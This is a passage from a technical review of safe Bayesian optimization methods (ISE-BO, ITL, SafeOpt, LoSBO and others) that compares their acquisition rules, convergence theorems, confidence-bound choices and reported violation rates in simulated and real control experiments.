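Information in nats doesn't depend on the units of the measurements. If the engineer records safety in a unit ten times as large, the mean, the standard deviation and the noise all become ten times smaller. The ISE score uses only their ratios, so it stays the same. After the same change, SafeOpt-MC needed four trials instead of two to certify point 5.

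Bottero and colleagues nevertheless warn that the comparison works best when the objective and the safety function share the same scale. They don't explain why, but the reason may be that the GP's settings don't fit one of the functions. A change of units alone wouldn't matter if the user also converted the settings. In their tests on random functions, both GPs had a variance of 30 and a noise variance of 0.05. If the safety function had actually varied much less than that, its GP would have overestimated the uncertainty about safety and distorted the ISE score.

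The MES formula also has no noise term. The researchers prove that a noisy trial can reveal at most ½ ln(1 + σ²/s²) nats about the best value. With σ = 0.1 and s = 1, that limit is 0.005 nats, but the formula gives 0.69 nats at any point whose mean equals the assumed v, however small σ is. Used as written, the formula can therefore favour optimizing trials that would reveal very little.

A more basic problem is that equal amounts of information can differ greatly in usefulness. Half a nat of information about whether point 0 is safe is no use to an engineer who already knows that point 3 is better, but ISE-BO gives it the same weight as half a nat about point 5.

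### The two convergence theorems

SafeOpt's guarantee uses a reachable set based on the Lipschitz constant. ISE-BO has no such constant, so Bottero and colleagues define the reachable set differently. Starting from the safe seed, they consider every GP whose intervals are correct and extend at most ε on either side of the mean throughout the current set. They add a point only if all of these GPs would certify it as safe, and repeat until the set stops growing.

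Their first theorem covers ISE alone. With probability at least 1 − δ, the safe set contains the whole reachable set after N_S · N_ε trials. Here N_S is the number of truly safe points, and N_ε is a number of trials large enough to narrow every interval in a safe set that has stopped growing. As in SafeOpt's proof, the factor N_S allows for the safe set growing by only one point at a time.

The second theorem covers a combined rule. By trial N_S · N_ε the best reachable point is in the safe set, and by trial (N_S + 1) · N_ε the model's standard deviation at that point is at most ε. N_ε has a slightly different formula in this theorem.

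Both theorems require a finite list of candidate points, although one of ISE-BO's main attractions is that it can search a continuous range. The second theorem also replaces the MES score with

σ²(x) / (y − μ(x))²,

where y is a fixed number above the mean at every safe point. On its own, this picks the same point as MES with v = y. But ISE-BO compares the score with ISE, so its size matters too. When θ is 3, the substitute is 0.11 and the MES score is 0.008. The rule in the theorem therefore spends more trials on optimizing than the rule in the experiments would.

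The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. The proof assumes only that the mean is between −2β and 2β. With β = 2, a noise variance of 0.01 and γ as low as 1, the bound guarantees a variance of 0.05 throughout a fixed safe set only after more than 10⁶⁵ trials. Trying every point in the set once would achieve the same if the starting variance is at most 1.

### How ISE-BO performed

Bottero and colleagues first compared ISE-BO with MES restricted to the safe set and with a version of SafeOpt that certifies points using the GP's own bounds. They used 50 random problems with two settings, gave each method 100 trials, and scored the results by simple regret.

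When one function was both the objective and the safety function, ISE-BO, SafeOpt and the restricted MES did about equally well. The restricted MES expanded the safe set as a by-product, as Safe-UCB can in such problems. When the two functions were drawn independently, the restricted MES did very poorly, while ISE-BO and SafeOpt still performed similarly to each other. This confirms that a selection rule must reward expansion, but information gain gave no clear advantage over width.

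SafeOpt matched ISE-BO when the noise was the same everywhere and both functions had the same scale, even though it was mostly just trying the most uncertain safe point. It used Lipschitz constants of 0.01 and 1, whereas a typical slope of these random functions is about 18 in each direction. With constants that low, most safe points pass the test for expanders, so the test rarely affects which point SafeOpt chooses.

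The next test used a function of one setting with a narrow safe passage:

f(x) = e^(−x) + 15e^(−(x−4)²) + 3e^(−(x−7)²) + 18e^(−(x−10)²) + 0.41.

A single function served as both the objective and the safety function, and the search started at x = 0. To the left, the function rises to about 11. To the right, it falls to about 0.66, close to the safety threshold of 0, before reaching much higher peaks near 4 and 10. To reach those peaks safely, the search needs very precise estimates of the function's values in the dip.

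Over 50 runs, ISE-BO first found the good region on the left. Trials there then became less informative than trials in the dip, so it gradually crossed the dip. The restricted MES sampled mostly on the left. SafeOpt crossed efficiently only with a suitable Lipschitz constant, and took longer when the constant was too low or too high. The researchers designed the function to expose this weakness, so the test gives little indication of how often it matters.

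ISE-BO also had lower simple regret than the width-based rules in the uneven-noise tests with 4 and 6 settings mentioned earlier, which had 30 runs each. The restricted MES had the highest regret. The function's value was about 0.7 at the seed, 1.2 at two intermediate peaks and 3.2 at the two highest peaks, six units from the seed. Every setting was safe, so the methods differed in how quickly they could certify distant points.

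On a simulated Furuta pendulum, the methods tuned two gains to keep the rod upright with as little movement and effort as possible. ISE-BO and SafeOpt again performed comparably over 30 runs, and both beat the restricted MES.

*Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a survey, says that information-based rules typically outperform others in Bayesian optimization. The evidence is weaker for safe optimization, where ISE-BO was clearly better only when the noise was uneven or SafeOpt had an unsuitable Lipschitz constant. Bottero and colleagues claimed improved data efficiency in their 2024 abstract. In the 2026 journal version, they still claim data efficiency but drop the word "improved", which fits the results better.

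### Learning only about possible optima

*Transductive Active Learning* replaces the two scores with one. Its rule, ITL (information-based transductive learning), separates the points the search may try from the points it wants to learn about, which are called targets. In safe optimization, it may try any point in the safe set S. The targets are

A = {x : u_g(x) ≥ 0 and u_f(x) ≥ the highest l_f in S}.

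A target could still be safe and could still be the best. SafeOpt's potential maximizers have to be in the safe set already, but these don't. ITL then tries the safe point whose measurement has the most mutual information with the function values at all the targets together. For a single function, the score is

½ ln[(σ²(x) + s²) / (σ²(x | A) + s²)],

where σ²(x | A) is the variance that would remain at x if we knew the function at every target. The formula uses the fact that mutual information is symmetric: a trial at x reveals as much about the targets as the targets would reveal about the trial. If knowing the targets would make the result at x easy to predict, then x is a good place to learn about them.

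In the seven-point example, the highest lower bound on the objective is 1.2, at point 3. Points 2, 3, 5 and 6 have upper bounds above this, so they are the targets, provided that the GP doesn't already rule out points 5 and 6 as unsafe. Point 0 isn't a target because its objective is at most 0.8, so ITL doesn't count what a trial at point 1 would reveal about point 0. Under the assumptions used for ISE-BO, a trial at point 4 would provide 0.60 nats of information about the safety value at point 5, and possibly some about point 6.

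If a trial had shown that the objective at point 3 was at least 2.5, points 5 and 6 would have stopped being targets. Expansion would then have ended because no uncertified point could still be the best. StageOpt's stopping test checks for the same condition, and ITL checks for it in every round. Losalka and Scarlett use a similar filter for monotone safety functions, but their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, still picks the remaining point with the widest interval.

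ITL also differs from ISE in that it measures information about the function's value rather than about whether a point is safe. For a trial with a correlation of 0.9 with its target, a starting standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the ISE score falls from 0.37 to 0.007 nats as the target's mean moves from the threshold to three standard deviations below it. ITL's score stays at 0.81 nats as long as the point is still a target. ITL can therefore use trials to learn about a point that is almost certainly unsafe, especially if β is large, because a large β keeps such points in the target set for longer.

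ITL measures how much a trial would reveal about the whole target set, while ISE measures this for only one point at a time. A related rule, VTL, picks the trial that would most reduce the total variance of the targets.

### What ITL guarantees

Trials inside the safe set can't always settle what happens outside it. If point 4 has a correlation of 0.9 with point 5, then knowing the function exactly at point 4 still leaves 19% of the variance at point 5. *Transductive Active Learning* calls the variance that would remain after learning the function exactly throughout the safe set the irreducible uncertainty. For a fixed safe set and fixed targets, it proves that after n trials

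variance at a target ≤ irreducible uncertainty + Cγ_A/√n,

where C is a constant and γ_A is the most information that n trials in the safe set could provide about the targets. A smaller target set can make γ_A much smaller, so the bound falls faster. This is the theoretical case for ignoring points that can't be the best.

The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a trial never becomes more informative because of other trials. This assumption can fail, for example when one measurement gives the sum of a target value and an unrelated disturbance, and another gives the disturbance alone. The second measurement reveals nothing about the target by itself, but becomes very useful after the first. The assumption holds exactly for a GP when the targets include every point the search may try. In safe optimization they usually don't, but the result extends to cases where the assumption holds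 approximately.

For safe optimization, where both sets change in every round, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe. If the reducible part of the uncertainty goes to 0, it also guarantees that after some trial n*, the value at the recommended point is always within ε of the best reachable value. ITL chooses the recommended point the same way as SafeOpt. The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant and extends to continuous ranges. It doesn't give a simple formula for n*, so it can't show that ITL needs fewer trials than SafeOpt.

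ITL's reachable set can also include regions that SafeOpt can never enter. A Lipschitz test that certifies a point also certifies everything on the straight line leading to it, so it can't certify points across an unsafe gap. A GP can certify them if its kernel links the two sides. One experiment used a wavy function with three safe bumps and a kernel built from a sine wave. ITL's targets were all the points that might be safe but weren't yet certified. Within 100 trials, ITL had found the third bump and SafeOpt hadn't.

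ITL sampled at the top of a bump, where measurements revealed most about the wave, but it was able to jump the gap because it used the GP to certify points as safe. Other rules that certify points this way could also cross the gap, but none could do so safely if the function didn't really repeat.

### ITL against the other rules

The same paper compared ITL with the earlier rules on three simulated problems. One version of SafeOpt estimated its Lipschitz constants from the GP, another was given the true constants, and a third used the GP-based test for expanders. GoOSE used GP-UCB as its optimizer and ranked targets by their distance from the proposal.

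| Problem | Candidates | Runs | Rules that had difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, with the optimum far from the seed | 500 points | 10 | All versions of SafeOpt, GoOSE, ISE-BO |
| Two settings, with a round safe region and the best view to the north-east | 2,500 points | 10 | ISE, ISE-BO |
| Quadcopter controller | Four gains, each from 0 to 20 | 25 | SafeOpt, GoOSE |

ITL and VTL matched or beat the best rival on every problem, and VTL was generally slightly ahead of ITL. In the first problem, the GP-based version of SafeOpt failed to expand the safe set far enough. It certifies points the same way as ITL, so the difference there came from the choice of trials. The researchers attribute the failure to the test for expanders, which considers only one future trial. SafeOpt was slow even with the true Lipschitz constants, but that comparison also reflects its more conservative way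 of certifying points.

In the second problem, ISE wasted trials because it expanded the safe set without regard to the objective. The quadcopter had three seconds to fly to a target position and hover there, while staying at least half a metre above the ground. The search varied one randomly chosen gain at a time, with 2,000 candidate values for each.

GoOSE might have done better with the path-based heuristic that Turchetta and colleagues recommend, or with an optimizer less likely than GP-UCB to choose distant points. The first two problems also had only ten runs each. ISE-BO did well on the one-dimensional function its developers designed and poorly on the one-setting problem here, which suggests the ranking depends heavily on the test problem.

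ITL expanded less selectively than its definition suggests. In the two-setting problem, its first 100 trials spread in nearly all directions, much like SafeOpt's. Just outside the true safe region, there are usually points that the search can neither certify as safe nor rule out as unsafe. It can't measure the objective at these points, so it often can't show that they are worse than the best safe point, and they remain targets all around the safe region.

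The researchers therefore tested a version that weights each target by its probability of being the safe optimum. It draws functions from the GPs, finds the best safe point of each and uses those points as the targets. This amounts to extending MES to points outside the safe set. In the two-setting problem, this version focused on the promising side and converged faster than the original, but it converged more slowly when expansion was difficult. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of problem they have faces much the same choice as with StageOpt's switching time.

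### Newer algorithms

Several safe algorithms from 2026 still use SafeOpt's lists of potential maximizers and expanders instead of information gain. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* tries the most uncertain setting on either list. Tokmak and colleagues also pick the setting with the widest interval, but they simplify the test for expanders. A safe setting counts as an expander if it is the closest safe setting to at least one uncertified setting and isn't already a potential maximizer. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* builds the same two lists from its own confidence intervals.

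One possible reason is SafeOpt's much longer record on real machines. Stenger and colleagues describe numerous control applications of SafeOpt and its variants, while the tests of ISE-BO and of ITL for safe optimization described above were all simulations. Another possible reason is computing time, since ISE-BO has to search over pairs of points, and ITL's score involves the correlations among all the targets, which can number in the thousands on a fine grid.

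## Does the choice of rule change how safe or how cautious the search is?

An acquisition rule chooses among points certified as safe, but it doesn't certify them. A "cautious" search can therefore mean one that requires strong evidence before certifying a point, one that explores most of the reachable safe set before optimizing, or one that keeps its trials well within the safety limit.

β and the model determine how much evidence certification takes. The rule determines how much of the safe set the search explores and how close to the limit it works, and these two kinds of caution often conflict. StageOpt is thorough because it expands the safe set first, but this sends it to the edge of the set, where the margin is smallest. In the seven-point example, Safe-UCB stays at point 3, where the safety value is at least 0.9. SafeOpt starts with points 1 and 4, where the lower bounds are only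 0.1 and 0.2. Safe-UCB keeps the larger margin and misses the best point.

### Why every rule inherits the same guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval is correct at every step. If they are all correct, every point in the safe set is safe, so the search can't break the limit whichever one it tries. Fiedler and colleagues likewise note that once SafeOpt's safe set contains only safe settings, nothing else in the algorithm can cause a violation. The intervals stay valid for any rule that chooses points from past results, and the same δ covers the whole run, so a search that makes 100 trials at the boundary has the same guarantee as one that never goes near it.

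The rule can still affect β slightly. The formula from the StageOpt paper uses γ, the most information that any set of trials could provide. Fiedler and colleagues instead use the trials the search has actually made. For a noise variance s² of at most 1, their version is

β = B + (R/s)·√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the tried settings. The determinant is larger when those settings are far apart. If B, R and s are all 1 and δ is 0.01, ten trials at a single point give a β of 4.4, and ten trials at unrelated points give 5.0. A rule that explores widely therefore has to use slightly wider intervals for the same δ.

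### The β that theorems require and the β that engineers use

Experiments usually fix β at 2 or 3. Fiedler and colleagues tested how often this fails, using 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. A valid β for these functions is above 10, because the formula starts from B. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and computed the intervals with β = 2. On average, the function left the intervals somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was larger, at 3,882, so the intervals must have failed most of the time for some functions and rarely for others. Success with a fixed β on one machine is weak evidence that it will work on another.

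An interval can be wrong without leading to an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt. With β = 2, it broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With β calculated from the formula above using the true norm, it never broke the limit. When they set the norm too low, at 2.5, it broke the limit in 1,338 runs, even though β was always above 2.5. In their 2025 paper, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure in practice that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe if their safety depends on a bound on the norm.

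A valid β also slows the search. Suppose that a noise-free trial gives a safety value of 1, the starting standard deviation is 1, and the kernel is squared exponential with length scale ℓ. The GP then certifies new points up to a distance of

ℓ·√(ln(1 + 1/β²)).

That is 0.47ℓ for β = 2, 0.32ℓ for β = 3 and 0.10ℓ for β = 10. Crossing the same safe region takes nearly five times as many steps with β = 10 as with β = 2. If the user overestimates the norm by a large factor, the search may be unable to leave its seed. A fair comparison of rules needs the same β for each, because a smaller β can make a poor rule look efficient.

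Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes β from the safety test. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known limit E, and certifies x after a trial at x′ with result y if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

In the seven-point example with E = 0.05, a reading of 1.1 at point 4 certifies point 5, because 1.1 − 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. If L and E are correct, this test can't certify an unsafe point, whatever the GP predicts. LoSBO is otherwise the same as SafeOpt, and the user can change β during the search to explore better without risking safety. But SafeOpt's proof of full exploration no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore in unusual cases, although they saw no such failure in their experiments.

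### How often did the rules break the limit?

Bottero and colleagues counted violations in tests on random functions with two settings. All the safe methods certified points the same way, so differences between them reflect the choice of rule. The average was 0.001 for ISE-BO and both versions of SafeOpt, 0.004 for MES restricted to the safe set, and 0.379 for unrestricted MES.

These figures must be fractions of all trials, which means ISE-BO and SafeOpt broke the limit in about 0.1% of trials, restricted MES in 0.4% and unrestricted MES in 37.9%. The researchers label the figures as percentages in one place and as violations per run in another, but neither can be right. Each method made 10,000 trials across two tests, each with 50 runs of 100 trials. A single unsafe trial would already be 0.01% of that total, or 0.01 violations per run, so an average of 0.001 would be impossible under either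 label.

Confining the search to certified points therefore prevented nearly all violations, and the choice among those points made little difference. The gap between 0.1% and 0.4% is small compared with the reported spread of 0.7 percentage points for restricted MES. The gap may also arise because a rule that keeps returning to one wrongly certified point adds a violation each time.

A violation rate of 0.1% of trials is not negligible, because it means one violation for every ten runs of 100 trials, even though the GP in these tests had the right kernel. Failure rates per trial are also much smaller than failure rates per run, such as the 29% that Fiedler and colleagues found for SafeOpt with β = 2. The two results come from different functions as well, so they don't show that one implementation was safer than the other.

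### Does testing the boundary become risky when the model is wrong?

If the intervals are too narrow, the rules lose their shared safety guarantee, and a rule that samples near the safety limit has less room for error. Suppose that β = 2 and that two certified points each have a standard deviation of 0.2. One is at the edge of the safe set, with a lower bound of 0.05, and the other is in the interior, with a lower bound of 0.8. If the true value at each point is three standard deviations below the mean, rather than at most two, the edge point is unsafe, with a value of −0.15, while the interior point is still safe, with a value of 0.6.

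Expanding the safe set quickly raises the risk of a violation, because the model could be wrong about each newly certified point. A search that never leaves a correct seed has no violations, so a low violation rate can also mean that the search achieved little.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of rule affects how often the search breaks its limits. In the motor tests of Wang and colleagues, the version that expanded the safe set first broke the limits more often than the SafeOpt version. On the small racing car, SafeOpt broke the lap-time limit in about 7.6% of its trials and the goal-directed COAT-MPC in about 1.5%. A lap counted as safe if it was not too slow, so a rule that pursued fast laps also moved away from the limit. The car tests had only three runs per method, and the difference could also come from how each method certified points as safe.

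If anything, the violation counts from the random functions are evidence for the opposite, since nothing steers restricted MES toward the boundary when the objective is unrelated to safety. But the model was correct in those tests, and theory predicts no difference between the rules in that case. A more decisive experiment would give several rules the same wrong kernel and the same β, then count unsafe trials.

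Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a wrong kernel, and it had violations despite a target of zero. Their method, which adjusts β during the search, kept the violation rate below whatever target they set. When they allowed more violations, it spent less time at its most cautious setting, where β is infinite, and found better solutions. In that experiment, changing how the method certified points as safe affected both safety and performance.

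### How the measure changes the ranking

In the seven-point example, after three trials, the search that expanded through point 4 had lower simple regret but slightly higher cumulative regret than the search that stayed at point 3. After a fourth trial, its cumulative regret was also lower. A paper could therefore report either rule as better by choosing the measure or the length of the test.

Regret also depends on the reference value. Suppose the best safe point anywhere is 1.0 better than the best reachable point. Measuring regret from the former instead of the latter adds 1.0 to every safe rule's regret on each trial. The rules keep the same order on a given function, but even a perfect rule's cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. Bottero and colleagues measured simple regret from the best reachable value, and unrestricted MES ended with a negative regret because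 it found better points that no safe rule could reach.

### Why the sample bounds don't settle the question

The theorems limit the number of trials without relying on a test problem, but they don't show which rule is faster. Each gives only an upper limit, and a rule with a higher limit may still be faster on every real problem. SafeOpt's limit contains the factor N + 1, where N is the size of the largest reachable safe set. StageOpt's first stage has the same factor, GoOSE has N, and ISE-BO has the number of all truly safe points.

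The factor N in the bound covers the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one point at a time, but the set rarely grows that slowly. If an engineer doubles the number of candidate values for each of two settings, N becomes about four times as large, although the machine and the information from each trial are the same. ISE-BO's bound even increases if there is a large safe region that the search can never reach.

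The bounds also differ in what they guarantee. SafeOpt's bound covers the whole search, StageOpt's first bound covers only expansion, and ISE-BO's bound uses a different definition of the reachable set.

### Differences between the tests

The remaining evidence comes from experiments, but their designs vary too much to combine the results into a single ranking. The last row in the table is CoSBO, a method introduced in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* that starts SafeOpt with data from similar systems.

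| Method tested | Settings tuned | Runs | Compared with | Measure | Same function for objective and safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 2 | 100 functions × 100 seeds | Safe-UCB | Simple regret | Yes |
| StageOpt | 2 | 30 combinations of functions × 10 seeds | SafeOpt | Best value so far | No |
| GoOSE | 1 and 2 | 40 and 10 functions | SafeOpt, StageOpt | Average regret | Yes |
| ISE-BO, even noise | 2 | 50 per test | SafeOpt, MES with and without the restriction | Simple regret | In one of two tests |
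| ISE-BO, uneven noise | 4 and 6 | 30 per test | Width-based rules, MES with and without the restriction | Simple regret | Yes |
| COAT-MPC | 2 | 5 simulated, 3 real | SafeOpt, GP-UCB | Best lap, cumulative regret, violations | Yes |
| CoSBO | 1 | 15 networks × 10 starts | SafeOpt, unsafe random search | Best value so far | No |

GoOSE's test used the same function as the objective and the safety constraint and measured average regret, a combination that penalizes expanding the safe set. StageOpt's test used separate functions and a different measure, so the two papers' results against SafeOpt aren't directly comparable.

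The SafeOpt baseline also differs between studies. Some researchers certified points with a Lipschitz constant and others with the GP, and the constants for the expander test ranged from nearly 0 to the true value. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmark problems a significant gap in Bayesian optimization for control, and they have started TuneControl, a small shared collection of tuning tasks that other researchers can add to.

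### Recent algorithms that change the intervals but keep the rule

Several algorithms from 2025 and 2026 build on SafeOpt by changing how it certifies points or what data it starts with. They keep SafeOpt's widest-interval rule, so their results are more informative about caution in certification than about how to choose among certified points.

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak and colleagues compute β from simulated noise instead of fixing it. For one function, the published settings require 71 noise samples at the first trial and 171 at the 200th. The resulting noise bound may fail at any one trial with a probability of up to 10%, and the method still needs the function's norm.

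With mild, even noise, it performed about as well as SafeOpt with the classic intervals. With noise that varied across settings and had frequent extreme values, it explored more cautiously and stayed safe, while the classic version broke the limit. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers gave the classic version a noise level R of 0.00001. At a setting of 0.5, the actual noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11, roughly 10,000 times as large as R. No value of R would have been strictly valid for this noise, but a realistic one would have made the classic search much more cautious.

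The researchers also tuned two settings of a simulated robot arm. There were no violations in 200 trials, although the best settings were close to the safety limit. In this test, β grew more slowly than the square root of the number of trials. The researchers don't prove that β always grows this slowly, and if it grows too fast, the intervals may never become narrow enough for the search to finish.

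The pendulum experiment in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* used no β. Tokmak and colleagues draw many random functions that agree with the measurements, allowing for noise, and use the highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds. Drawing more functions tends to widen the interval, so the number of draws replaces β. In one example with 1,000 candidate points, the standard calculation required 21,338 functions. A second method, which checks how many of the functions touch the bounds, needed only 674 in its final set and gave tighter intervals over most of the range.

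This method also recomputes the safe set from scratch in each round, so a setting can lose its certification, which can't happen in SafeOpt. Its guarantee is weaker because it applies to each trial separately, with a probability of 90% in the experiments, whereas SafeOpt's δ covers the whole run. Over 20 trials, a 10% failure rate would allow two unsafe trials on average. There were none on the real pendulum, but 20 safe trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, even if the trials were independent and equally risky. The guarantee also assumes that the random functions resemble the real one, which is a modelling choice like the choice of kernel.

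CoSBO tunes antennas in mobile networks, where measuring one setting can take a day. It finds the antenna in the network most similar to the one being tuned, adds ten of that antenna's data points to the GP, and then runs SafeOpt. The GP gives the borrowed points less weight than new measurements. In simulations, CoSBO found the best antenna tilt about seven trials sooner than ordinary SafeOpt. With data from poorly matched antennas, it did about as well as SafeOpt.

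In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions before the search had explored any of them. This helps the search escape a poor seed, but it makes safety depend on how similar the two antennas are. The paper reports no violation rate, so the tests don't show whether the faster start led to more unsafe trials. The researchers set β to 2 in a formula that uses √β, so the intervals extend only 1.41 standard deviations on each side. Even if the GP is right, the true value at a given setting is below such an interval about 8% of the time, compared with 2% for a multiplier of 2. The researchers found that a longer length scale improved the results for tilt, but warn that it raises the risk of unsafe trials.

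*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* changes the safety requirement. Its algorithm, SafeOpt-CPC, keeps the rate of violations below a chosen level and can fall back on an existing default, such as the standard treatment for a patient. In tests on film ratings and a chemical reaction, only a few of the potential violations it identified were real, so it was more conservative than necessary. When the researchers raised its tolerance, it used the default less often and found better safe settings.
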